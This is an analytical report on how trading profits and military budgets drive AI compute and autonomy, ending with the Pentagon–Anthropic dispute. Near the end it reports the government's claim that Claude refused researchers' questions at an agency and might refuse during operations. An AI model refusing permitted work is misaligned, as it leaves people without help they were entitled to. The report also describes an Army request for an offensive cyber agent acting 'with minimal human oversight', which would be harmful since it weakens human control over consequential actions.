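Part of what trading firms earn comes from forecasting prices over longer periods, and they use their chips for this forecasting. Larger models make better forecasts but take longer to run. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* describes how Khoury, a Hudson River Trading employee, spends much of his time on this trade-off, looking for the most accurate model for a given speed.

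Jane Street, the trading firm with the largest known compute contracts, uses different models and hardware depending on how quickly it must make a decision. songkwwwwwww describes this in *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, a summary of an interview with Ron Minsky, who co-leads the firm's technology group. For decisions in under 100 nanoseconds, the firm attaches specialised chips directly to the network cable and runs very simple models on them. When it has microseconds or milliseconds, it can run more sophisticated models. For decisions that can wait hours or until the end of the day, it uses large models, which can run in a distant data centre where space and power are easier to find. In an episode of the firm's podcast, Signals and Threads, Minsky and a colleague discuss how its researchers moved from simple linear models to deep neural networks, the family of methods behind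 modern AI.

It's unclear whether buying compute is the same kind of contest as buying speed. In Budish and colleagues' model, spending on speed is pure waste. Spending on compute can produce better forecasts, which can make prices more accurate and so help other people decide what to invest in. But if every large firm trains a similar model on similar data, each may have to keep buying chips just to keep up, and the profits would go to the companies that sell the chips. Minsky's account is consistent with both possibilities. Jane Street has to keep retraining its models because they get worse as markets change, and its researchers always have more experiments in mind than chips to run them on.

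### Jane Street

Jane Street is mainly a market maker, which means it offers to buy and sell the same securities all day and earns the difference between the two prices. It also holds some positions for weeks or months. Anirban Sen of Reuters, citing documents and people familiar with the matter, reported that Jane Street's net trading revenue in 2025 was a record $39.6 billion, ahead of the $35.8 billion at JPMorgan, one of the largest banks in the world. Jane Street has 3,500 employees, so it earned about $11 million in net trading revenue per employee.

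AI models don't account for all of this revenue. Markets were volatile in 2025, which tends to help market makers regardless of how much compute they own. Jane Street also holds shares in private companies and counts the gains as trading revenue. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reported that such investments added about $830 million in the third quarter, most of it from the AI company Anthropic. The Anthropic gains came from owning part of an AI company, not from using AI to trade. Jane Street doesn't publish how much its forecasting models earn, and even the firm may find this hard to work out, since the same trade can depend on a model, a fast connection and a trader's judgement.

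The firm's spending on compute is easier to see, because the sellers like to announce it.

| Compute | Reported size | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | About $6 billion, length not stated | Joint announcement, April 2026 |
| Cloud contract with Crusoe, a competitor of CoreWeave | About $13 billion over five years | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, September 2026 |
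| One data centre in Texas | 4,032 GPUs | Jane Street |
| Computing cluster as a whole | "Tens of thousands" of GPUs | Jane Street |
| A data centre of its own | 100 to 200 megawatts | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg; talks at an early stage |

GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. The Texas count comes from Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center*, and the total comes from the firm's job advertisement *Machine Learning Researcher*. According to DCD's *Quant trading firm Jane Street plans data center* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg report on the planned site, the firm wants about ten times its current capacity and expects to have hundreds of thousands of GPUs soon.

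*Crusoe Signs Roughly $13 Billion AI Cloud Deal With Jane Street*, a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit, says the contract covers both training and inference (running trained models). Crusoe declined to comment and Jane Street didn't respond, so the amount remains unconfirmed. If the $13 billion figure is right, the five-year contract costs an average of $2.6 billion a year, about 7% of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue. If the CoreWeave commitment also runs for five years, which neither company has said, the two together cost $3.8 billion a year, or just under 10% of that revenue.

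Jane Street can easily afford these sums, though they would be large for almost anyone else. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026) reported the firm's total pay, and the Crusoe contract costs a little over a quarter as much per year. Sen later reported trading revenue of $16.1 billion for the first three months of 2026, which is more than the Crusoe contract costs over all five years. The contract would be harder to afford if revenue fell by 75%, since it would then take about 26% of what remained.

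In the announcement, CoreWeave (2026) quotes Jane Street as saying that the platform lets its researchers "move at the pace our competitive business demands". Customers quoted in press releases usually praise the supplier, but competition is also the reason that models of rivalry predict. The timing fits too, since the record revenue came before the largest contracts. This is good evidence that trading returns pay for larger compute budgets, but weaker evidence that they create the demand for compute, because a firm with modest profits might want the chips just as much and be unable to afford them.

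These figures don't show how much authority Jane Street has given its models. The firm says in its advertisement that deep learning models power its trading strategies. Presumably no one approves each resulting order, but that was already true of market makers using much simpler programs.

Some evidence suggests that Jane Street keeps people involved where the most money is at stake. According to songkwwwwwww's summary of the interview, models do well in normal conditions, but human traders handle extreme volatility better, and the most volatile days are also the most profitable for a market maker. If that's right, Jane Street has a financial reason to keep its traders as well as to buy chips. But the firm may exaggerate how much it needs people, since the interview was partly about hiring them.

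Spare compute could in principle encourage a firm to delegate trading to AI agents, because running another agent costs very little once the firm has paid for the chips. Jane Street seems to have other uses for its chips. It retrains old models, tests strategies against past data and runs simulations, none of which requires giving an AI permission to trade.

The interview includes a small example of a firm accepting more risk to deploy sooner. Jane Street may leave backup generators out of clusters that only train models, because waiting for the generators can delay the chips by six months. A power cut would then stop the training, but the risk looks sensible because the firm would bear nearly all of the loss.

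Lenders carry some of the financial risk of these contracts. The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe* reports that, before the deal was public, Crusoe was seeking a loan to buy chips, backed by its contracts with Jane Street. Campbell's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* reports trouble with the debt for a data centre connected to the firm. If a compute budget collapses, lenders can lose money even when every model works as intended. This is an ordinary credit risk that would exist whatever the data centre was used for.

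### Hudson River Trading, Citadel Securities and XTX

Jane Street's closest rivals earn much less, and outsiders know less about their chips. Sen put Hudson River Trading's 2025 trading revenue at about $12.3 billion. Blockworks reports that the firm trains its models in a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain, where water from a fjord cools the chips, but does not give the number of chips.

Citadel Securities, a market maker owned by Ken Griffin, earned almost the same. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) reported revenue of $12.2 billion in 2025, up 25% from the year before, with earnings of about $6.5 billion before interest, tax and similar items. The firm has no publicly known compute contract on Jane Street's scale, so it either buys less compute or discloses less about what it buys.

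XTX Markets, a London algorithmic trading firm, has the largest building plan of the three. DCD's *Financial trading firm XTX to open data center in Finland* describes a 250-megawatt campus, although the first building will have only 22.5 megawatts for computing. XTX's chief technology officer gave the same reason as Jane Street, that modern deep learning models need vast amounts of compute.

Four firms are too few to show that higher profits lead to more chips. Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities earned nearly identical amounts but may have very different compute budgets. XTX's plan is large compared with anything announced for either firm. How much compute a firm wants probably depends on how it trades. A firm that makes its money by filling small investors' orders has less use for a forecast of next week's prices than one that holds positions until next week.

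All four firms compete on prediction as well as speed, and the three that have disclosed anything about their chips run or are building their own data centres. A contest over compute would produce this pattern, but so would each firm noticing separately that AI had become useful for forecasting prices. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether a firm buys more compute when a rival does, and nobody outside these firms has the purchase dates and amounts needed to check.

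### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Trading profits have also helped to create a developer of general AI. Liang Wenfeng and other engineers started the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in the mid-2010s to trade shares with machine learning. As the fund grew, it spent some of its income on computing clusters, including Fire-Flyer 2, which it built around 2021 with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The United States restricted exports of such chips to China the following year, after High-Flyer had acquired its own.

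In 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company to work towards artificial general intelligence. High-Flyer funded it, so DeepSeek didn't have to persuade outside investors that it would make money soon. It also inherited chips and engineers who knew how to run thousands of them together, which few Chinese start-ups had. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models on many tests, and let anyone download it. Within days, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a single trading day.

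Trading returns did speed up AI development in this case, but in a way that the usual argument about delegation overlooks. High-Flyer bought general-purpose equipment for trading, and its founder then found a more interesting use for it in AI research. This didn't require giving a trading system any more freedom. The trading chips contributed less directly than is sometimes suggested, because DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 chips of a newer type, the H800. The fund's earlier spending gave DeepSeek a head start in experience and in compute for research.

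DeepSeek is a single case, and people tell its story because the outcome was remarkable. Many other funds have bought GPUs and kept using them to forecast share prices. Some of what DeepSeek achieved might also have come a little later from large Chinese technology companies, which were working on language models with far more money than High-Flyer had.

Jane Street supports general AI differently, by investing in it. Besides its stake in Anthropic, it bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares alongside its cloud contract with the company, and The Next Web reports that it led a $700 million funding round for Etched, which designs AI chips. Jane Street puts money from trading into AI companies, and when their valuations rise, it records the gain as trading revenue, which it can spend on more compute. This resembles the feedback between income and hardware in Sytsma's model, except that it depends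 on share prices, which can fall.

### A fund that lost

The London study succeeded because its data showed who had lost, but figures on trading firms' revenue, like an exchange's public record, mostly cover winners. These firms are private, journalists write about record years, and a firm that spent heavily on AI and did badly has no reason to announce it. If twenty firms had bought chips and fifteen had lost money on them, the public evidence might look much as it does now.

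The hedge fund Situational Awareness is an exception. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it after publishing an essay of the same name in 2024, in which he argued that AGI could be much closer than most people thought and advised investors to prepare for a boom in AI infrastructure. In *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, Duprey (2026) writes that the fund pays $18 million a year for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and lost 65% of its value in one quarter.

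Neither number is well established. Duprey attributes the spending to the fund's own reporting and gives no source for the loss. He got the daily figure by dividing $18 million by 365, which is correct but implies more precision than a round annual number supports. He also says that three companies made up three quarters of the portfolio and that the forced sale wiped out practically all their value, taking 75% off the fund's returns. That is hard to reconcile with a total loss of 65%.

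He attributes the loss to borrowing. The fund held as much as four dollars of investments for each dollar of its own. At that ratio, a fall of about 16% in the price of the shares it held would wipe out 65% of its money, and AI stocks fell by more than that. Its lenders demanded cash, and it had to sell most of its share portfolio to Citadel, the hedge fund that Ken Griffin also owns. A fund with the same shares and no debt would have lost money that quarter but stayed in business. One of the three large holdings was CoreWeave, the company that Jane Street had bought into.

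Duprey says that the fund uses Claude "to help pick stocks" and calls the work model-driven research, which could mean anything from summarising company accounts to recommending purchases. There is no indication that Claude could place orders or decide how much to borrow, and the portfolio closely followed the view that Aschenbrenner had published before the fund existed. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the fund's gains of more than 1,000%, or the loss that followed, as evidence of how well AI picks stocks or runs a fund.

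Situational Awareness's $18 million bill is small for a fund of its kind. Duprey cites a report that the fund had grown to well over $20 billion, which makes the bill less than 0.1% of its assets. Jane Street's reported contract with Crusoe costs about 144 times as much per year, but it pays for chips to train and run Jane Street's own models, whereas Situational Awareness rents a finished general-purpose model.

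After the loss, the fund cut its spending on Claude from $23 million a year to $18 million. That is a reduction of about 22%, much less than 65%. This may be because reading a company's accounts takes the same number of tokens whether the fund then invests $10 million or $1 billion. Such research is therefore cheapest, relative to what it might earn, for the funds that manage the most money.

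## What states gain from autonomy and what they pay for it

Unlike a trading firm, an army can't calculate the return on a faster machine. The war in Ukraine has come closest to providing a measure, because both sides use attack drones in huge numbers and jam each other's radios, which lets soldiers compare drones that steer themselves with drones that don't.

### Jamming

Most of these drones are small "first-person-view" aircraft that carry an explosive. The pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies to drown out the video, the commands or both. It works best in the last few hundred metres of the flight, because by then the drone is far from its pilot, low enough for hills and trees to block the signal, and close to the jammer, which defenders often mount on the vehicle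 they want to protect.

*Terminal guidance* is a way round this. The pilot flies by hand until the target appears on the screen, then marks it. Software on the drone tracks the marked object across camera images and steers towards it without a radio link. This gives the drone only a little autonomy, since a person still chooses the target and the software flies only the last stretch.

Giving drones even a little autonomy seems to be worth a lot. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar (2025) put the success rate at 10–20% for hand-flown drones and 70–80% for drones with AI guidance. Suppose, with invented prices, that an ordinary drone costs $500 and a guided one $800. At a 15% success rate, an army uses about seven ordinary drones per hit and spends about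 $3,300. At 75%, it uses one or two guided drones per hit, spends less than $1,100, and saves its pilots several flights.

These figures are estimates from people close to the Ukrainian drone programme, and nobody has tested both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming. Crews may save their guided drones for clear days and easy targets, and developers have a reason to report good results. The starting figure is also in doubt. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimates that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones fail to reach their target, which means 20–40% succeed. Guidance would then make a drone about two and a half times as likely to reach its target, rather than five times, which is still a good return on $300.

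Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and commands and can't be jammed. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but the pilot stays in control until impact. Jamming therefore creates demand for any drone that doesn't need a radio, and the share of that demand that goes to autonomous drones depends on how well the alternatives work.

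Letting a drone find its own target is a much larger step. It would help where the pilot loses the signal before seeing anything to attack, or where one person has to launch dozens of drones at once. The Ukrainian success rates provide little evidence of how well it would work, because they mostly concern targets that a person had already picked.

### Cheap drones and the people who fly them

Benjamin Jensen, who works at the same Washington think tank as Bondar, told the military news site Task & Purpose that in the war with Iran, $100,000 drones were destroying radars worth many times as much. At that price, an attacker could use up to 50 drones on a $5 million radar without spending more than the radar cost.

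The case for cheap drones becomes a case for autonomous ones when the pilots cost more than the aircraft. The Pentagon plans to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to go from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. Flying a thousand drones at once takes a thousand trained pilots if each controls one drone, but only fifty people if each can supervise twenty.

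Drones can also keep soldiers out of danger. Jensen gives the example of a drone that defends a front-line position so that no soldier has to. An army that values its soldiers' lives might pay for the drone even if it cost more than a soldier's wages, though the lives saved wouldn't appear in any budget.

The same prices put a defending state at a disadvantage. If its interceptors cost far more than the drones they shoot down, an enemy can exhaust the defender's money or stock of missiles. The defender then needs cheap weapons that it can aim quickly, which is another reason to automate.

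### Returns from speed

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that an interceptor in space might be able to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in its first 90 seconds of flight, before it separates into decoys and several munitions. Waiting for an officer's approval would use up some of that time. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael used the interceptor as an example of why the department's rules on autonomy need updating.

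The argument for speed in network defence is similar, although the deadline is less clear. An intruder who gets into one computer usually has to reach others before doing serious damage, and security companies call the time this takes *breakout time*. CrowdStrike, which sells defensive software, put the average for criminal intrusions at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. An analyst who is awake and not swamped with alerts can respond in 29 minutes, but the fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds, which is too short for anyone to investigate an alert and approve a response.

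CrowdStrike's figures on speed cover criminals, and the company profits when customers worry about speed. A foreign intelligence service may stay hidden in a network for months, and reacting in seconds helps a defender little if noticing the intrusion took half a year. Where speed does matter, it may be enough to let software disconnect one suspicious machine from the network and do nothing else, which would stop many fast intrusions. A false alarm could still be harmful if that machine were routing supplies to troops, but an operator can reconnect it.

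### A request for $54.6 billion

The most striking sign that the United States wants more autonomous weapons is its budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that tests and buys drones and the software that coordinates them. The office absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme for buying thousands of cheap drones (Breaking Defense, 2026). The group received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon asked for about 240 times as much for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

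Some accounts put the Pentagon's request at $53.6 billion and others at $54.6 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the larger figure combines $1 billion in discretionary money, which Congress votes on each year, with $53.6 billion in mandatory money. The mandatory money would come from a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

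The increase is smaller than it looks. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion brings together "all unmanned efforts" for the first time, including training and maintenance, and that the group could take up to five years to spend it. Spread over the full five years, it averages $10.7 billion a year, still far more than the $500 million the Pentagon requested for Replicator in fiscal 2025.

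The Department of War, the Trump administration's second name for the Department of Defense, published a breakdown in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

| Purpose | Request, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones for air, sea and land | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defence against enemy drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying drone forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | 4.5 | 8% |
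| Training, personnel and exercises | 4.3 | 8% |

Only the fourth row is mainly about autonomy. The third row covers spending on things like leased sites and shipping containers. The last shows that the Pentagon still expects to need many people, including operators and commanders who know how to use these systems.

Most of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's $54.6 billion seems to be for drones that already exist. That money is part of a $75 billion total for drones and counter-drone systems. In April 2026 a defence official told reporters that the "vast majority" of the total would go towards evaluating, buying or modifying systems already in use, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). If "vast majority" means at least three quarters, no more than $19 billion is for research. Even if the group received all the research money, about two thirds of its $54.6 billion would go to existing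 systems.

This supports the claim that money speeds deployment, since an army can field a working drone sooner than one that engineers have yet to design. It is much weaker evidence about autonomy, because the same row of the table could fund both a drone that a pilot flies by hand and one that picks its own target, and "modifying" a system could mean anything from a new battery to new targeting software. DefenseScoop (2026) found that officials said little about what the group does, and further details of the request are classified.

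In the same budget overview, the Pentagon requests $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure to replace the separate clusters of chips that its branches now buy as they need them. The plan includes a central site for training models, regional centres alongside the military's commands, and computers in containers for use near the front. The request is ten times the one for drone-coordination software and about three and a half times Jane Street's reported $13 billion contract with Crusoe. The chips could run a targeting system or just sort maintenance records.

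### What Congress did with the request

By early December 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 defence budget, but the group looked likely to get only a small part of what the Pentagon wanted. The defence authorisation bill that the House passed in July included the $1 billion of discretionary money but none of the $53.6 billion, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's version had the same amount. Authorisation bills set policy and approve programmes, while separate appropriations bills provide the money. The House Appropriations Committee had also offered $1 billion in June.

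The rest depended on the reconciliation bill, which was meant to provide a total of $350 billion for defence. Rainey (2026) reported in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* that by late October, Pentagon officials were planning for a total budget of about $1.1 trillion instead of the $1.5 trillion President Trump wanted. The Democrats' gains in the November elections made the bill harder to pass, and McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that it was probably no longer an option. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

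Senate appropriators were a little more generous. Their November bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, adds $3 billion for the group, spread across the military services. If this comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group gets $4 billion, about 7% of what the Pentagon asked for and almost 18 times its 2026 budget. In December Trump insisted that his total "cannot be cut", but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that reconciliation appeared to be at a dead end, with temporary government funding due to run out on 11 December.

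Congress's stated objection was to how autonomous weapons were funded, not to their value. House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Senate appropriators argued that one-time money doesn't give manufacturers a reason to expand.

The Senate bill does, however, show some of the senators' priorities, because they had to choose which parts of the reconciliation request to move into the regular budget. Of the nearly $69 billion they moved, the largest share, $40.6 billion, was for long-term missile production contracts. The drone group accounted for about 15% of the reconciliation request, but its $3 billion is only about 4% of the amount moved. After a war with Iran that had depleted American weapons stocks, senators apparently preferred buying more of the missiles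 they knew to expanding drones rapidly.

The Senate Armed Services Committee also tried to use funding as leverage for oversight. Its bill would limit the group's funds, and the defence secretary's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Orders to adopt AI quickly

Budgets depend on Congress, but a defence secretary can order the armed forces to use AI without waiting for it. In January 2026 Hegseth issued the AI Acceleration Strategy, announcing that the United States would become an "AI-first" fighting force. It sets up seven projects, each with one leader who answers for its progress:

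- *Swarm Forge* brings combat units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- *Agent Network* develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- *Ender's Foundry* builds AI-based simulations of war.
- *Open Arsenal* tries to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons within hours.
- *Project Grant* uses AI to plan and adjust pressure on adversaries, so that deterrence depends less on guesswork.
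- *GenAI.mil* gives the department's staff access to commercial frontier models.
- *Enterprise Agents* develops agents for office work.

The amount of delegation varies widely across these projects. GenAI.mil can help a clerk draft a letter, and a bad draft harms nobody if the clerk checks it. An agent in Agent Network could influence which target a commander attacks, but the strategy covers "decision support" as well as carrying out attacks, and an officer may still approve each attack.

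Hegseth ordered that the latest models reach military users within 30 days of their public release, and he made meeting this deadline an important criterion for future purchases. He wanted first demonstrations from the seven projects by July 2026. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive internal requirements not set by law, and named testing, security approvals and contracting among the areas where delays had to be eliminated. The strategy accepts imperfect alignment, meaning that a model may not reliably do what its users intend, on the ground that moving too slowly is more dangerous.

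This is unusually direct evidence for two of the three claims. A government that believes speed brings an advantage ordered faster deployment and made some safety checks easier to waive. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* quotes Michael giving the same reason in public: "Speed defines victory in the AI era." Whether the order raises risk depends on what the board waives. Some military approvals repeat work that another office has already done, and removing those would not make anything less safe. But 30 days is a short time to find out whether an agent that worked well with last month's model still works with the new one.

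The Pentagon's reconciliation request included only $500 million extra for the strategy's seven projects, about half of one percent of the $102.5 billion it sought for new technology and autonomy. The department planned to use the money to automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. By December, reconciliation appeared to have no chance of passing, so the projects may have to proceed without the extra funding.

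By July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office had already awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop agents for military tasks. When it signed OpenAI's agreement, the Pentagon committed only about $2 million, or 1% of the maximum. Even at their full value of $800 million, the four awards are small compared with what these companies earn from other customers. A company might still want one for the access it brings to larger contracts later. But Anthropic was willing to lose its place as a supplier when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026.

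### A request for a cyber agent

On 16 July 2026, a public notice invited companies to propose an AI agent for US Army Cyber Command, which conducts the Army's operations on computer networks. The program is codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. According to Help Net Security, which summarises the notice and documents that Sam Biddle of The Intercept obtained, the tool should navigate a network by itself, and identify and neutralise threats or targets. It is mainly for offensive missions. The project's page requires it to operate "with minimal human oversight".

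Few official documents state a requirement for autonomy so plainly. The requirement appears to be partly practical, because the tool has to work in networks with no outside connection. An operator who can't communicate with an agent can't approve its actions, just as a pilot can't steer a drone whose signal is jammed. Operators would keep some control, since they could set in advance what the agent should attack and where, much as a commander approves a group of targets once and leaves the weapon to strike them.

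A drone that misses its target usually damages something nearby, but an AI agent that misidentifies a network during a cyberattack may disrupt a service that people far from any battlefield depend on. Experts warned The Intercept that an agent might pass through civilian networks, such as a water company's, on its way to a target. Cyber Command didn't answer the publication's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

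Nobody outside the project knows whether ECHOTRIBBLE has produced a working tool. Asking companies for proposals costs the Army very little, and armed forces ask for many things they never get. The project is therefore good evidence that part of the US Army wants agents that act with little supervision, but not that the Army has such agents.

### China and Britain

China, the rival that American officials mention most often, publishes much less detail about its defence spending. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about $245 billion, up 7.2% from 2024. The government divides this spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, so a reader can't tell how much goes to drones, let alone autonomous ones. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, describes "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, which shows that Chinese planners expect it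 too.

In *Harnessed Lightning*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) identified 343 purchases of AI equipment in the Chinese military's public procurement records from 2020. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles were the largest group. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, not counting secret contracts. This was roughly in line with what outsiders thought the United States was spending, so this kind of evidence might have reassured a rival in 2020, but it is too old to reassure anyone about 2026.

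China's diplomatic position also leaves plenty of room for autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for talks at the United Nations, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they start, so a weapon with an off switch would fall outside it even if nobody had time to use the switch.

Britain publishes more and spends far less. Alongside its *Strategic Defence Review* (2025), the government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems over the current Parliament, which lasts up to five years. That is about $1 billion a year, close to what the House offered the American group for 2027. The government also promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons by 2027, so that a drone or satellite that spots a target can quickly pass it to a unit that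 can hit it. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As with the American wording, a commander could meet that standard by anything from approving each shot to setting limits in advance.

Britain isn't racing the United States, and it fears Russia more than China, yet it is buying the same kinds of systems. The security dilemma could explain this, with each state reacting to a rival. But each state could also have watched the war in Ukraine and concluded that drones work. Budgets alone can't show which explanation is right, much as chip purchases can't show whether trading firms are racing.

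### How public money attracts private money

Private investors increasingly pay to develop autonomous weapons before any government has agreed to buy them. In June 2025 Anduril, an American drone and defence software company, raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion. That is about 30 times its 2024 revenue, so investors are betting on contracts that governments haven't signed yet. In the same month Helsing, a German company that makes AI software and attack drones, raised €600 million.

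A large budget request makes drone production look like a better investment even before Congress votes on it. In its overview, the Pentagon calls part of its drone purchases an "industrial demand signal", meaning that manufacturers should expect more orders. A company can show investors that signal, raise money for a factory, and then offer the government drones sooner and more cheaply. The Pentagon can also lend directly. It asked for $20 billion to support its Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies important to defence and tries to bring in private lenders. That money is a reserve against loans that go bad, so it could support far more than $20 billion in lending. An earlier law allows up to $200 billion in lending.

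The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes its strongest case against one-time money when it argues that moving long-term purchases out of the annual budget undermines the stable signals that encourage private investment. An investor who expects $54 billion once and nothing afterwards should build a small factory or none. The Pentagon planned to reduce this problem by buying heavily in the early years, then buying just enough to keep production lines open.

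Venture capital probably speeds deployment, because companies can build and test weapons without waiting for a contract. Its effect on autonomy is harder to predict. Investors profit from selling drones to governments regardless of how autonomous the drones are, but a company whose advantage over older manufacturers is its software has a reason to persuade armies to let that software do more. Its investors also have a reason to lobby for larger military budgets, since a valuation of 30 times revenue will fall if the orders don't arrive.

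### What happens after the money arrives

A budget request is fairly good evidence of what officials want, especially if they would cut existing programmes to fund it. Michael has suggested that the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap drones if Congress rejected the reconciliation money, according to ExecutiveGov. The plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general also suggests that officials consider autonomy important. The Pentagon published a timetable for the command on 3 December, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is doubtful.

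It can take a long time to turn the money into equipment, though. Congress gave defence about $150 billion through reconciliation in 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts almost a year later. Once a contract is signed, a company has to build the drones, a unit has to learn to use them, and a commander has to decide how much the drones may do without human approval.

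A decision to let a weapon attack without human authorisation may not show up in a budget. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request, for example, included $789 million to develop the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed fighter that flies alongside piloted ones. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* describes a design in which the aircraft looks for enemy interceptors and air defences, and attacks them on its own once the pilot authorises it. If the Air Force later removed the need for the pilot's authorisation, the aircraft would cost about the same.

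## What happened when a supplier refused

A supplier's terms of use can show more about how much freedom a state wants than a budget can, because they cover what the state may do with a system it has already paid for. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over two restrictions in Anthropic's terms. Anthropic refused to drop them, and the Pentagon tried to exclude the company from all defence work.

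### From a contract to a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic received a two-year Pentagon award of up to $200 million, one of four. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon's terms were already looser than those for commercial customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and couldn't see directly how the military used the model.

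In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform for the department's staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use".

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

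Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026). He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after talks had collapsed.

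### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that the law and the elected government decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier shouldn't add its own rules. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, made a more practical argument on CNBC in November. He said the military's supply chain consists largely of companies that develop weapons, so a model they can't use for that work is a risk to the supply chain.

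In court the government also argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two pieces of evidence for this. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms.

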